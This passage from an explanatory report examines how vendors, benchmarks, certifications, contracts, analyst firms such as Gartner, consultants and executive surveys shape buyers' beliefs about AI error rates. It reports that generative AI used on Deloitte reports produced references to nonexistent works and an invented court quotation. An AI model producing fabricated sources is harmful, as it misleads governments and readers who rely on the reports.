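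The FTC alleged that Workado's model was trained to classify only academic writing accurately, while customers submitted marketing copy. Workado's accuracy claim may therefore have been reasonable for academic writing but false for its customers' text. The FTC announced no fine, but its final order requires Workado to have reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work when it makes the claim. Workado must also email eligible customers about the settlement.

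Evolv's mistakes were more dangerous because its AI scanners screen people for weapons in more than 800 US schools. The FTC alleged in 2024 that Evolv had advertised that its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless personal items and cut labor costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. If that means half of the students without weapons set off the scanner, a school of 1,000 would have to search about 500 students every morning.

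Evolv's two main promises, to detect weapons and to avoid false alarms, conflict with each other. A scanner set to catch nearly every weapon will also stop people carrying laptops and water bottles, and reducing those false alarms lets some knives through. A school has to run the scanner on one setting, but a vendor can quote the detection rate from a sensitive setting and the false alarm rate from a less sensitive one. Both figures can be true even though no customer will get them at the same time, so a buyer should ask for both rates at the same setting.

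In the settlement, Evolv agreed to let certain schools cancel contracts, generally multiyear ones, that they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Evolv replied that the FTC had challenged only its marketing, not the "fundamental effectiveness" of its technology, according to the business news site PYMNTS. That distinction may not reassure a school that relied on the marketing to decide whether it still needed metal detectors.

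IntelliVision, which makes facial recognition software for home security systems, claimed that its software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and zero gender or racial bias. The FTC alleged that the company lacked evidence for either claim. It also alleged that IntelliVision had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people and computer-made variants of those images, although the company claimed to have used millions of faces. An FTC order made final in January 2025 bars IntelliVision from making such claims without competent and reliable testing to support them.

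A buyer could have checked at least one of IntelliVision's claims, because the US standards agency, NIST, tests and ranks facial recognition algorithms. *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*, an article from the law firm Faegre Drinker, notes that the complaint used NIST's results. Buyers of chatbots that answer residents or tools that summarize medical records will often find no comparable public test of the product they are considering.

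The 2026 cases have had less to do with error rates. In August, the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening". *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes the allegations that the firms told customers they could target advertisements using conversations captured by smart devices, when the service used no voice data and consisted of reselling email lists at a markup. If that is right, the voice feature did not exist, so it had no error rate for a customer to ask about.

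DiResta also reports that the FTC now avoids restricting AI products just because someone might misuse them, but still pursues companies for false claims about what their products can do. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement under which a company may be deceiving customers if it misrepresents how likely its system is to produce inaccurate outputs, which would include understating a failure rate. However, the FTC's announcement was mainly about companies that distort outputs for ideological reasons, so it is hard to predict how much effort the agency will put into claims about error rates. States may do more. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) reports that state attorneys general are using existing law against companies that overstate what their AI can do, especially those that market products as substitutes for licensed professionals.

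### Benchmark scores as sales evidence

Workado's model had been trained to classify a different kind of text from what its customers had. Buyers face a similar problem with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Companies that make large AI models publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and firms that build products on it often repeat those scores in their sales presentations.

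A score of this kind describes the model, but the customer is buying a product that also includes the vendor's instructions, documents and safety filters, any of which can make it perform better or worse than the model alone. The FactSheet study suggests that buyers seldom get a comparable figure for the product itself. A city buying a chatbot may therefore have a public score for the underlying model and an unexplained internal figure for the chatbot.

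Companies can also choose which scores to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by having visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh and colleagues found that a few companies could enter many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before it released its Llama 4 models.

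Publishing only the best of 27 scores, as Milgrom's salesman shows only his best results, raises the reported score even if the versions are identical. If they are identical and each measured score differs from true quality by a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. In practice the versions differ, so part of the winner's lead is real, but a buyer who sees only the published score cannot tell how much.

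The company might also sell a different version from the one it tested. In April 2025, the operators of Chatbot Arena said Meta should have made clearer that its high-scoring Llama 4 entry was customized to appeal to human voters. They also disputed parts of the analysis by Singh and colleagues. Even without selective reporting, the votes measure which answer people prefer. A visitor who asks about tax law may prefer the clearer answer without knowing that it is wrong, and an insurer needs to know how often that happens.

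Singh and colleagues found that large companies also had the advantage of receiving much more of the site's data than others. They estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) together received about 30%. In their experiments, training on such data improved results on similar questions by up to 112% in relative terms. A company can therefore raise its score by training on this data, but the improvement may not carry over to a customer's work.

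A broader criticism is that benchmarks may lack construct validity, meaning that they may not measure what their makers say they measure. A "reasoning" benchmark made of old exam questions may partly measure whether a model has seen the answers before. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. Many had weaknesses in how they defined the ability being tested, chose the tasks or scored the answers. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

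A missing margin of error matters when a buyer chooses between products on a small difference in scores. If a model answers 90% of 200 questions correctly, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way, so a rival that scores 92% may be no better. A sales slide that ranks the two models first and second makes the difference look more certain than it is.

A single benchmark score leaves out how consistent a model is, as Kelly and colleagues' 2026 test showed. Buyers can still use benchmarks to rule out weak models, since a model that fails at reading ordinary documents is unlikely to handle insurance claims. To estimate how often a model will fail on those claims, buyers need to test it on similar ones.

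### What a security certificate covers

Kuehnert and colleagues found that agencies that get little information about performance often rely on external certifications, such as SOC 2 and ISO standards, as a rough sign that a vendor is well run. This is reasonable, but an executive who sees "independently certified" on the same slide as "95% accurate" may wrongly assume that the accuracy figure has been certified too.

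SOC 2 is a report in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria, which fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report includes security, and the vendor chooses which of the others to add. In a Type 1 report, the accountant assesses the design of the controls on a given date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six months or a year.

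For a fraud tool, an accountant might check that the vendor removes the accounts of staff who leave, encrypts customers' claims and tests its backups. An insurer should care about all of these checks, but none of them tests the tool on a set of known frauds to count how many it misses.

Processing integrity comes closest to covering error rates, because it concerns whether a system processes data completely, accurately and on time. But the accountant judges this against the vendor's own objectives for the service. A tool that receives every claim, runs the right version of the model and returns each score within a second could meet those objectives and still give high scores to honest customers. An insurer that sees this category in a report should read the objectives before drawing conclusions about failure rates.

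ISO certificates have similar limits. ISO 27001 covers how an organization manages information security. ISO 42001, a newer standard, covers how it manages AI, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks and how it monitors its systems. A certified company has probably thought about errors more systematically than one with no process. But ISO 42001 sets no maximum failure rate, so products from two certified companies can have very different failure rates.

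Some buyers have less to go on than this. Public buyers in Ontario, for example, relied on vendors' own attestations.

### What the vendor promises in the contract

A vendor that believes its sales claim could put it in the contract as the kind of guarantee Akerlof described, but standard software contracts usually leave the risk with the buyer. The vendor supplies the product "as is", warns that AI outputs may be wrong, and makes the customer responsible for checking them before use.

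Two other common clauses weaken the sales claim further. Under an "entire agreement" clause, the written contract replaces whatever the parties told each other beforehand, which can make it hard for a customer to enforce a figure from a presentation. A liability cap limits what the vendor has to pay, often to the fees for the previous 12 months. Under such a cap, an insurer that pays $200,000 a year for a tool and loses $2 million to frauds the tool misses could recover at most a tenth of the loss, and only if it first showed that the vendor had broken a promise.

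US law generally allows such disclaimers between businesses. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales that nearly every state has adopted, implies a promise that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose, but it lets sellers exclude that promise with clear wording such as "as is". Courts have disagreed about how far the code applies to software used over the internet. But a disclaimer may not protect a vendor from a regulator. As DiResta explains, the FTC warns in its proposed policy statement that companies cannot correct customers' expectations with a disclosure buried in the terms of service.

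Buyers can misread the promises vendors make. Many contracts include a service-level agreement that guarantees, for example, 99.9% availability, which engineers and salespeople often call reliability. This guarantee allows the service to be down for almost nine hours a year, and it doesn't limit how many answers can be wrong while the service is running. An executive who hears "99.9% reliable" may reasonably think it means one error in 1,000 answers.

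Since nearly all vendors disclaim accuracy, a disclaimer is weak evidence that a product is bad. A vendor's response to a request for an accuracy commitment may be more informative. For example, an insurer could ask for a refund of part of the quarterly fee if more than 4% of a random sample of 500 answers are wrong, with named reviewers and a written definition of "wrong". Both sides would then have to agree on what counts as a wrong answer before the system processes any claims.

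A good vendor might still refuse a 4% limit. If its product fails 3% of the time, chance alone would push the sample's error rate above 4% in about one quarter out of 13. The failure rate also depends on things the vendor can't control, such as badly scanned invoices or a sudden change in the kinds of claims the insurer receives. The insurer could offer to exclude unreadable documents or use a larger sample. If the vendor advertises 1% errors and still won't accept the limit on those terms, the insurer has good reason to doubt the 1%.

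## Field research on analyst firms and consultants

An insurer that doubts a vendor's error rate can pay an analyst firm or consultant for a second opinion. These firms see far more products than any single buyer, but they often earn money from the vendors they discuss. The most detailed research on analyst firms concerns Gartner. For *The Sociology of a Market Analysis Tool*, Pollock and Williams followed the making of one Gartner ranking for a year. Pollock questioned analysts, vendors and customers at conferences, and an IT manager who had recently become a Gartner client gave the researchers access to his email. Gartner's analysts said little about their methods, so the account relies heavily on people who dealt with them. The ranking covered large business software packages that predate generative AI.

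### How Gartner makes a Magic Quadrant

The Magic Quadrant is a chart that plots the vendors in a market on two axes, "ability to execute" and "completeness of vision". Vendors that score high on both are Leaders. Those strong only on execution are Challengers, those strong only on vision are Visionaries, and the rest are Niche Players.

According to Gartner's *FAQ*, the firm first chooses an established market. It may cover emerging markets in a different kind of report, so the buyer of a very new kind of AI product may find no Magic Quadrant for it. Gartner then sets criteria for including vendors, such as market presence, product features and customer interest, which it judges partly from its clients' inquiries. A small vendor with an unusually accurate fraud tool can be left out because few people have asked about it. Gartner warns that exclusion doesn't mean a vendor isn't viable.

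Vendors that qualify receive a questionnaire. The marketing director of one consistently high-ranked vendor told Pollock and Williams that the response was about 50 pages long and covered everything from product strategy to features and architecture. Vendors also brief the analysts. The analysts talk to the vendors' customers too, including some the vendors offered as references. They then score each vendor, and their colleagues review the draft. One analyst told Pollock and Williams that 16 or 17 people might review a controversial document.

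The scores cover 15 weighted criteria. Seven concern ability to execute: the product or service, the vendor's viability, sales and pricing, responsiveness to the market, marketing, customer experience, and operations. The other eight, which concern vision, include marketing strategy, innovation and geographic strategy. None of the 15 is a measured error rate. An analyst could consider errors under the product or customer experience, but the criteria don't require anyone to run the product on test cases.

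The weights can matter as much as the scores. Suppose an analyst scores two fraud tools from 1 to 3 on each of the seven execution criteria.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 2 | 3 |
| Sales and marketing (two criteria) | 3 each | 2 each |
| The other four criteria | 3 each | 3 each |
| Average with equal weights | 2.86 | 2.71 |
| Average with product counted three times | 2.67 | 2.78 |

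Tool B is the better product, but Tool A ranks higher if all seven criteria are weighted equally. An insurer that cares mainly about missed fraud would want to know the weights before drawing conclusions from the ranking.

In a conference talk that Pollock attended, a senior Gartner analyst explained why the firm gives so much weight to things other than the product. By the late 1990s, the analyst said, most software packages had much the same functions, and customers kept them for so long that buying one was like entering a partnership. The analyst concluded that a vendor's vision and ability to execute should make up about half of a buyer's criteria. This makes sense for payroll software, where a vendor that goes bankrupt or stops updating the product may be a bigger danger than a missing feature. It is less convincing for AI, because two fraud tools with identical feature lists can miss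 very different shares of the fraud.

Pollock and Williams also point out that the older criteria measured how well a system fitted a buyer's own needs, while the Quadrant compares vendors with each other. Gartner advises against using the Quadrant alone and recommends also consulting customer reviews, analysts and its Critical Capabilities reports, which compare products by use case.

### What customers tell the analysts

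Customers are analysts' best source of information about failures, but customers may have reasons to hide them. "Sergio", the IT manager in Pollock and Williams's study, was installing customer-management software from a vendor the researchers call SoftCo. Gartner doubted SoftCo's ability to execute and was watching three customers, including Sergio's organization, to see whether SoftCo could install its systems on time.

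Sergio wanted SoftCo to rank well, because a poor ranking might lead it to stop investing in the product he had just bought. He also used Gartner's interest to get SoftCo to send him better staff. As the launch approached, his team asked for a delay. Sergio resisted, although he knew the software had not been tested enough. He eventually had to postpone, and when the system went live it worked so badly that his organization shut it down for several days. Sergio told the Gartner analyst that the project was "continuing to go really well" and that he had delayed the launch to allow thorough testing, but he did not mention the shutdown.

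But the analyst had other sources. At a conference, he told Sergio that another SoftCo customer was £2 million over budget before it had even started installing the system. Sergio tried to defend the vendor but eventually conceded the point. In the next Quadrant, SoftCo moved up slightly but kept the same position relative to its rivals. A wide network of customers can therefore protect a ranking from one misleading report, at least when failures are as visible as a budget overrun. It protects less against frauds that a tool misses, because the customers don't know about those either.

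Outsiders also cannot tell whom the analysts consulted, because Gartner keeps its sources confidential. An IT director who had led a SoftCo user group complained that the analyst covering his sector had never called him.

### Whether vendors can pay for a better position

Gartner sells research to technology buyers and vendors, and also sells advice to vendors. It says that its evaluations and strategic advice are separate channels, and that vendors are included in a Magic Quadrant if they meet its criteria, whether or not they are clients. According to Gartner, its ombudsman, who handles complaints about the research, said in 2019 that vendors do not have to spend a certain amount to be included or to move up.

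People who have worked with the rankings mostly agree that vendors cannot directly buy a better position. In IIAR's *Do you need to pay Gartner to be in the Magic Quadrant* (2016), published by a professional body for people who manage vendors' relations with analysts, a specialist with 15 years' experience recalled clients who spent heavily and were left out, and others who spent nothing and did well. A former Gartner analyst wrote in Securosis' *The Gartner Tax and Magic Quadrants* that in seven years he never saw management ask for a change because a client had spent more. He thought analysts were more likely to mark down a vendor that tried to buy a better position. But he added that paying clients get longer and more frequent conversations with analysts. A vendor could use that time to learn what analysts value and correct the analysts' mistakes, which could improve its position without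 anyone acting dishonestly.

The best documentary evidence comes from a lawsuit against Gartner by NetScout, which sells network-monitoring software. Gartner rated NetScout a Challenger in 2014, and NetScout alleged that Gartner rewarded vendors for buying its consulting services. The Supreme Court of Connecticut's January 2020 decision, *Netscout Systems, Inc. v. Gartner, Inc*, describes the internal emails. In 2013 an analyst complained that NetScout, unlike its competitors, did not buy advisory services. The analysts who sold this advice also helped decide vendors' ratings, and Gartner judged their performance partly on the revenue they brought in.

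The timing of NetScout's downgrade looked bad for Gartner. On December 2, 2013, a draft placed NetScout among the Leaders. NetScout declined to take part in an advisory day on December 3, and a new draft on December 4 put it on the line between Leaders and Challengers. On December 5, after the lead analyst had "tweaked some of the weightings", it was well inside the Challengers quadrant. Several internal reviewers asked why it was no longer a Leader.

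But the court found that almost all the vendors' positions had worsened as the analysts adjusted the data, and that NetScout's relative position had stayed roughly the same. NetScout's expert witness found a correlation between spending and rank only by leaving out the two vendors that spent the most, which ranked about level with NetScout or below it. The court concluded that NetScout did not have enough evidence of a pay-to-play scheme to go to trial.

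The court also held that a vendor's position in a ranking is an opinion, since nobody can prove the choice of criteria and weights true or false. It compared Gartner's claims of objectivity to puffery, meaning sales talk too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. Gartner (2020) announced that the case had "affirmed the independence and objectivity" of its research. That overstates the result, because the court found insufficient evidence of bias and did not find that the research was objective.

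A correlation between spending and rank would be hard to interpret even if the data covered every vendor, because large vendors can afford more advice and may also deserve higher scores for viability and operations. A better test would follow vendors over several years and check whether those that began paying rose more than similar vendors that did not. That requires payment records, which outsiders can rarely get. Some analyst firms avoid the potential conflict of interest. A reader commenting on Pollock in *Why IT Vendors Should Take Industry Analysts (More) Seriously* gives the example of Real Story Group, which works only for buyers and takes no business from the vendors it evaluates.

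### Do rankings change what organizations buy?

Vendors and their advisers think Gartner's Magic Quadrant influences which vendors buyers consider. Influencer Relations' *Equipping Sales for the MQ Effect* tells sales teams that a Quadrant can make one vendor a prime candidate and keep another from bidding, though it offers no figures. Pollock found that Gartner's clients were wary of the Quadrant and joked about its flaws, but used it anyway.

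Pollock and Williams observed how an analyst's opinion affected one purchase. An English council was choosing a system to manage its contacts with residents, and it favored a young company that nobody on the team had heard of before. An IT manager asked Gartner about the company. Neither Gartner's UK office nor two specialists in the United States knew it, and Gartner wrote that the proposal was not necessarily in the council's best interests. The company replied that its product did not fit Gartner's categories. Another Gartner analyst then met the company, was impressed, and advised the council not to give too much weight to its being unknown. The council dropped the company shortly afterwards.

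Gartner's analysts initially based their advice on not having heard of the vendor, and nobody at Gartner had tested the product. A better-informed opinion came later but did not undo the damage. However, some members of the team had become skeptical of the vendor and were gathering support against it, so the first opinion may have mattered mainly because they could use it to persuade others. We can't tell from a single purchase how often this happens.

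People in an organization can also lose track of where advice came from. Christopher May, reviewing Pollock and Williams's later book for LSE, recalled working on university IT projects where people often mentioned what "Gartner" suggested, and taking a while to realize that Gartner was an analyst firm and not a colleague.

The NetScout case shows one way that rankings reach buyers. More than 4,000 of Gartner's subscribers viewed the 2014 report, but online reprints that vendors had bought received about 18,700 views. A vendor has little reason to buy reprints of a report that criticizes it, so many readers probably received the ranking from a vendor that had done well in it.

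Evidence that analyst firms influence AI purchases is limited. Pollock and Williams studied earlier kinds of software, and the NetScout case concerned network monitoring. A researcher could compare the later sales of AI vendors ranked just above and just below the cutoff for the Leaders category, since their products should be similar. If sales then differed, the label would be the likely cause. This would show only that buyers follow the ranking, and it would take a separate test to find out whether Leaders' products make fewer mistakes.

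### The Hype Cycle

Gartner's other famous chart, the Hype Cycle, plots expectations for a whole technology over time in five phases. A "trigger" starts the excitement, which climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations" and drops into a "trough of disillusionment". Expectations then recover along a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity". *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) explains that the shape combines a curve for hype, which rises and falls, with an S-shaped curve for the technology's gradual improvement. *Opinion formation dynamics* (2018) counted about 100 Hype Cycles a year, covering some 1,900 technologies.

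*A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) found that researchers had had little success in verifying experimentally that technologies follow this path. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a more favorable study from 2020, in which most of 151 emerging technologies, not including generative AI, went through all five phases.

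Other checks have found that few technologies follow Gartner's hype cycle. Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, reviewed the firm's yearly charts of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016. Of more than 200 technologies, over 50 appeared in only one year, and just a handful moved through the phases roughly as predicted. In 2024 *The Economist* estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through disappointment to wide use, and that six in ten of those that reach the disappointment phase never recover.

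These results partly depend on what counts as following the cycle. If a researcher uses Gartner's placements as the data, a technology can "follow" the cycle because Gartner's analysts moved it along the curve each year. If the researcher studies only technologies that are now in wide use, the sample leaves out the failures. Arie Rip, in a paper that Pollock and Williams discuss, calls the Hype Cycle a folk theory, meaning one that many people accept without checking it systematically. Pollock and Williams think the label neglects the work that goes into Gartner's tools.

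The Hype Cycle tracks expectations about a type of technology, so even a perfect one would not give an executive a product's failure rate. The insurer has to judge how one product performs on the insurer's own claims. An executive might reject a good tool because "AI agents" are sliding into the trough of disillusionment, or buy a poor one because the plateau of productivity is reported to be close.

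### A forecast about AI agents

Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of "agentic AI" projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. Agentic AI systems carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. Gartner was still presenting the forecast in Japan in August 2026, according to the business technology site DIGITAL X (2026).

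The announcement cites a poll of 3,412 people who attended a Gartner webinar in January 2025. Of these, 19% said their organizations had invested significantly in agentic AI and 42% that they had invested conservatively, while the others had not invested, were waiting or were unsure. The poll gives some indication of how interested Gartner webinar attendees are in agents, but the 40% figure does not follow from it, because it measured investment and most of the projects had barely begun. That figure appears to be the analysts' judgement, perhaps informed by conversations with clients.

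The forecast may turn out to be right, but to check it, someone would need a list of the projects under way and a rule for what counts as a cancellation. Executives might also mistake it for the rate at which AI agents fail. If 1,000 companies start projects and 450 cancel them because the software costs too much, the forecast comes true even if the agents made very few mistakes.

Gartner (2026) has since predicted that more than 10 billion autonomous agents will "clog public services" by the end of 2030. It argues that agents will make it easy to find and apply for benefits, but gives no count of the agents doing so now. In the same set of predictions, Gartner expects robots and other physical AI to help 80% of front-line workers at international companies by 2030.

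Pollock and Williams concluded that failed forecasts did not seem to hurt Gartner's reputation. Pollock watched a Gartner analyst review old predictions in front of more than 200 people. In 1996 the analyst had predicted that distance learning would be a mainstream activity on 80% of campuses by 2001. When he asked about ten years later who thought this had come true, very few people raised their hands. A few more did when he asked who had courses taught partly online, and he moved on to the next prediction. The audience laughed along. Pollock and Williams also concluded that Gartner's analysts defended their vendor rankings much harder than their broad visions of the future. Buyers should probably also take the rankings more seriously than the broad visions.

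### How consultants earn money from AI

Consulting firms sell advice on whether and where to use AI, and many also install it. Installation usually takes more people and more time, so it can bring in far more money than the advice. Suppose a firm charges an insurer $150,000 to assess whether it should automate its claims department, and expects $3 million for the installation if the answer is yes. If the firm concludes that the insurer shouldn't automate and says so, it loses a contract worth 20 times its assessment fee.

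AI is already a large business for these firms. Accenture reported $2.7 billion of revenue from generative and other advanced AI in its 2025 financial year, about 4% of its total, and $5.9 billion of new orders. It later stopped reporting these figures separately because AI had become part of so much of its work. Boston Consulting Group attributed about a fifth of its $13.5 billion revenue in 2024 to AI. Each firm defines AI work differently, so a project to clean up a client's data may count at one firm and not at another, and the firms have a commercial reason to count generously.

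Consultants also form alliances with the companies whose products they recommend. In a typical alliance, the vendor trains the consultants, the two firms develop products together, and each introduces customers to the other. In late 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Anthropic's Claude models. Deloitte announced that it would make Claude available to more than 470,000 of its people.

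Training on a product makes a consultant better at installing it and more likely to know where it breaks. It also makes other products less attractive to recommend, since the firm has already paid for the training. Large firms often have alliances with several competing vendors, which weakens the incentive to favor any one of them but not the incentive to recommend buying something. Before hiring a consulting firm, an insurer could ask which vendors it has alliances with.

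### What consultants know that clients do not

Researchers who study how management ideas spread often describe consultants as carriers. In *The Expansion of Management Knowledge*, a 2002 book edited by Kerstin Sahlin-Andersson and Lars Engwall, the carriers also include business schools and the media, and ideas change as carriers pass them on. A success story about AI can lose the conditions under which the tool was reliable. For example, a bank may find that a tool reads 97% of its typed English invoices correctly. After two presentations, the claim may have become that the tool "reads invoices with 97% accuracy", and an insurer with handwritten garage bills would have no way of knowing that the figure covered only typed invoices in English.

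In *The Big Con* (2023), Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington argue that consultants create an impression of expertise that often exceeds what they have, earn more than the value they add, and bear little of the cost when a project fails. They add that clients stop learning to do the work themselves, and so become less able to judge the next consultant's advice. This last point is especially relevant to AI, because a client that has never tested a system cannot easily tell whether its adviser has tested one properly.

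Gartner expects that by 2028, 70% of enterprises will abandon agentic AI that a vendor's visiting engineers built for them, according to the Ukrainian trade publication *Kompyuternoe Obozrenie*. Gartner's reasons are that costs will climb and that the companies won't be able to develop the systems alone once the contracts end. This is another forecast with a round number, but it describes the same dependence on outsiders that Mazzucato and Collington criticize.

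The usual reply is that consultants pool experience no single client has. The fraud tool described earlier misses ten frauds among the 9,320 claims it passes, so an insurer that rechecks 500 of them will probably find none. If a consultant has installed the tool at 12 similar insurers and each rechecks 500 claims, the combined 6,000 should contain about six missed frauds. That is enough to estimate the miss rate roughly, which none of the 12 could do alone. But this works only if the clients do the checks, count fraud the same way and let the consultant share the totals. Without the checks, a consultant may install the tool 12 times and not learn how much fraud it misses.

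Studies of consulting outside AI have mixed results on whether it helps clients. In a 2013 experiment, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave randomly chosen Indian textile plants free advice from a large consulting firm. Among other changes, the plants began to record their defects and review them regularly, and productivity rose by 17% in the first year. In 2019, Ian Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that higher spending on consultants was associated with lower efficiency in 120 English hospital trusts. Struggling hospitals may hire more consultants, so the hospital data are weaker evidence of cause than the experiment. However, the textile consultants had no follow-on product to sell to the plants.

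Neither study followed a purchase of AI or examined whether clients got better at estimating how often a system fails. Consultancies publish many surveys about AI adoption, but these measure what executives report and also serve as marketing. It is very hard to find direct evidence on whether a consultant's advice makes a buyer's beliefs about AI more or less accurate.

### Consultants' own mistakes with AI

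A Deloitte report shows that a firm selling AI advice can itself rely on AI too much. The Australian government paid about A$440,000 for the report, which reviewed the computer system that penalizes jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the government published it in 2025, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that do not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that the team had used a generative AI model, and agreed to repay the final installment of its fee. The government department said the recommendations had not changed.

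The second case came to light a few weeks later in Canada. Newfoundland and Labrador had paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for a 526-page plan for its health workforce. *The Independent*, a local news site, found at least four citations to research that did not exist, some naming real researchers as authors. Deloitte said it had used AI selectively to support a small number of citations and that it stood by its recommendations.

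Checking whether a cited article exists takes a few minutes, so these errors are strong evidence of poor review. If the firm's staff missed them, a client has reason to ask how they checked statements that are harder to verify. Both client governments also missed the errors when they accepted and published the reports, and outsiders found the false references.

The cases are weaker evidence about the advice itself. A recommendation to train more nurses may be sound even if one of the articles cited for it doesn't exist, although the reader has less reason to believe it. Two reports also aren't enough to calculate an error rate without a count of the others that Deloitte produced with AI. Public reports get more outside scrutiny than private ones. When an insurer pays for a confidential report on which fraud tool to buy, the insurer has to look up the references itself because there may be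 no academic or journalist to do it.

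## Surveys and interviews of executives

Executives have usually heard from vendors, analysts and consultants before they form a view of AI. Central banks and universities have surveyed thousands of executives about what AI has done for their firms, and companies that sell software or research have asked many more whether they trust it. Hardly any of these surveys measured how often executives expected AI to fail.

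### Surveys by central banks and universities

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, analyzed answers from nearly 750 senior financial executives, most of them chief financial officers (CFOs). The executives responded between November 2025 and January 2026, mainly through The CFO Survey, which Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. The median firm had 118 employees.

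More than 40% of the firms had not invested in AI in 2025. Of these, 42% said the technology was too immature, 36% said their staff weren't trained to use it, 36% had privacy concerns and 33% were unsure what it could do. Only 7% said they were unimpressed by it. The gap between 42% and 7% suggests that many firms called AI immature without first having a disappointing trial, though a firm that had one could have given either answer. The "immature" answer also doesn't show how many mistakes an executive expected or would accept.

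Despite these doubts, 85% of all firms expected to invest in 2026, compared with about 59% that had invested in 2025. If the existing investors continued, roughly two-thirds of the firms that had not invested were planning to start within a year. Some may have expected AI to mature quickly, and others may have decided to buy it anyway.

Baslandze and colleagues measured AI's effect on output per worker in two ways. CFOs estimated the effect directly, and their average answer for 2025 was a gain of 1.8%. They also estimated AI's effect on their firm's revenue and number of employees, and the researchers subtracted the percentage change in employees from the percentage change in revenue. For example, if AI raised revenue by 1% and cut staff by 0.5%, the implied gain is 1.5%. The average implied gain was 0.6%, a third of what the same executives estimated directly. For 2026, they expected a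 gain of 3.0% on the direct measure and 1.8% on the implied one.

The researchers explain this as a delay between improvements in work and the revenue they bring. Staff who write proposals faster this year may win more contracts next year, and customers may take a while to pay more for better service. In all four sectors the researchers compared, the perceived gain for 2025 was about equal to the implied gain for 2026, as would be expected if improvements made in 2025 raised revenue a year later.

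However, the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same people. CFOs who are too optimistic about AI could overestimate both what it has done and what it will earn, and the two figures would still match. Respondents to The CFO Survey have forecast their own firms' sales growth well in the past, which supports the researchers' explanation. But CFOs forecast sales every year, whereas they have had little practice estimating how much of a change in sales is due to AI. Asking them about 2026 revenue after the year ends would be a better test.

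*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia over the same winter. Of these, 89% reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity in the past three years, and the average gain was about 0.3%. The executives expected an average gain of 1.4% over the next three years, though 60% expected no effect. US executives expected the largest gain, about 2.3%.

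The two surveys got rather different results for the United States. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported a gain of less than 0.3% over three years, while CFOs surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues reported 1.8% for a single year. Wording probably explains part of the difference. Yotzov and colleagues asked about sales per employee, which an executive can look up. Baslandze and colleagues asked about "output per worker", which is vaguer and lets a CFO count paperwork that gets done faster. Brent Meyer, an economist at the Atlanta Fed, worked on both papers, so a small change in a question can matter even when the researchers are careful and know each other's work.

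Yotzov and colleagues also asked executives how much they used AI themselves. The average was about 1.5 hours a week, and 28% did not use it at work at all. If an executive asks a chatbot 15 questions in that time and 2% of its answers are wrong, the executive will get a wrong answer about once every three weeks, and may not notice it. That is too little experience to estimate an error rate from, and the questions are probably nothing like insurance claims.

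Both surveys measure the benefits of AI but not its failures. A fraud tool could miss half of all fraud and still raise output per worker because it sorts claims quickly. Another tool could be right nearly every time and save nobody any work. An executive's expectation that AI will add 1.4% to productivity therefore doesn't show what error rate they have in mind, or whether they have one in mind at all.

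### Surveys about trust

Commercial surveys address reliability more directly, with questions about trust, confidence and accuracy. Peck's *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (2026) gives results by rank from a survey of US office workers by Charter, a workplace research and media company. Workiva, which sells software for financial reporting, announced its survey results in *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026). Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) summarizes a survey for SAS, which sells data and AI software.

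Heise's *As precise as the railway is on time* describes a Harris Poll survey of senior data executives, commissioned by Dataiku, which sells a platform for building AI systems. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) explains that the technology publication VentureBeat surveys its own readers and panel members. The lowest figure comes from a survey by the research arm of *Harvard Business Review*, which Lichtenberg covered for *Fortune* in the article *HBR* (2025). Amazon Web Services and Workato, which sells automation software, sponsored that survey.

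| Sponsor | Who answered | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 5,002 US office workers who use AI, including 503 executives (August 2026) | People who trust AI more than their own judgement | 32.8% of executives, 16.3% of individual contributors |
| Workiva | 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals, including 847 top executives (2026) | Executives at least somewhat confident that AI output is accurate without human review | 84% |
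| SAS | 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries (2026) | People who trust agentic AI | 66% |
| Dataiku | 812 senior data executives at companies with over $1 billion in revenue | People who think top management overestimates AI's accuracy | 68% |
| VentureBeat | Separate groups of readers and panel members in July and August 2026 (140 in August) | Firms using agents that let them make some software changes without human review, or plan to within a year | 75% in July, 56% in August |
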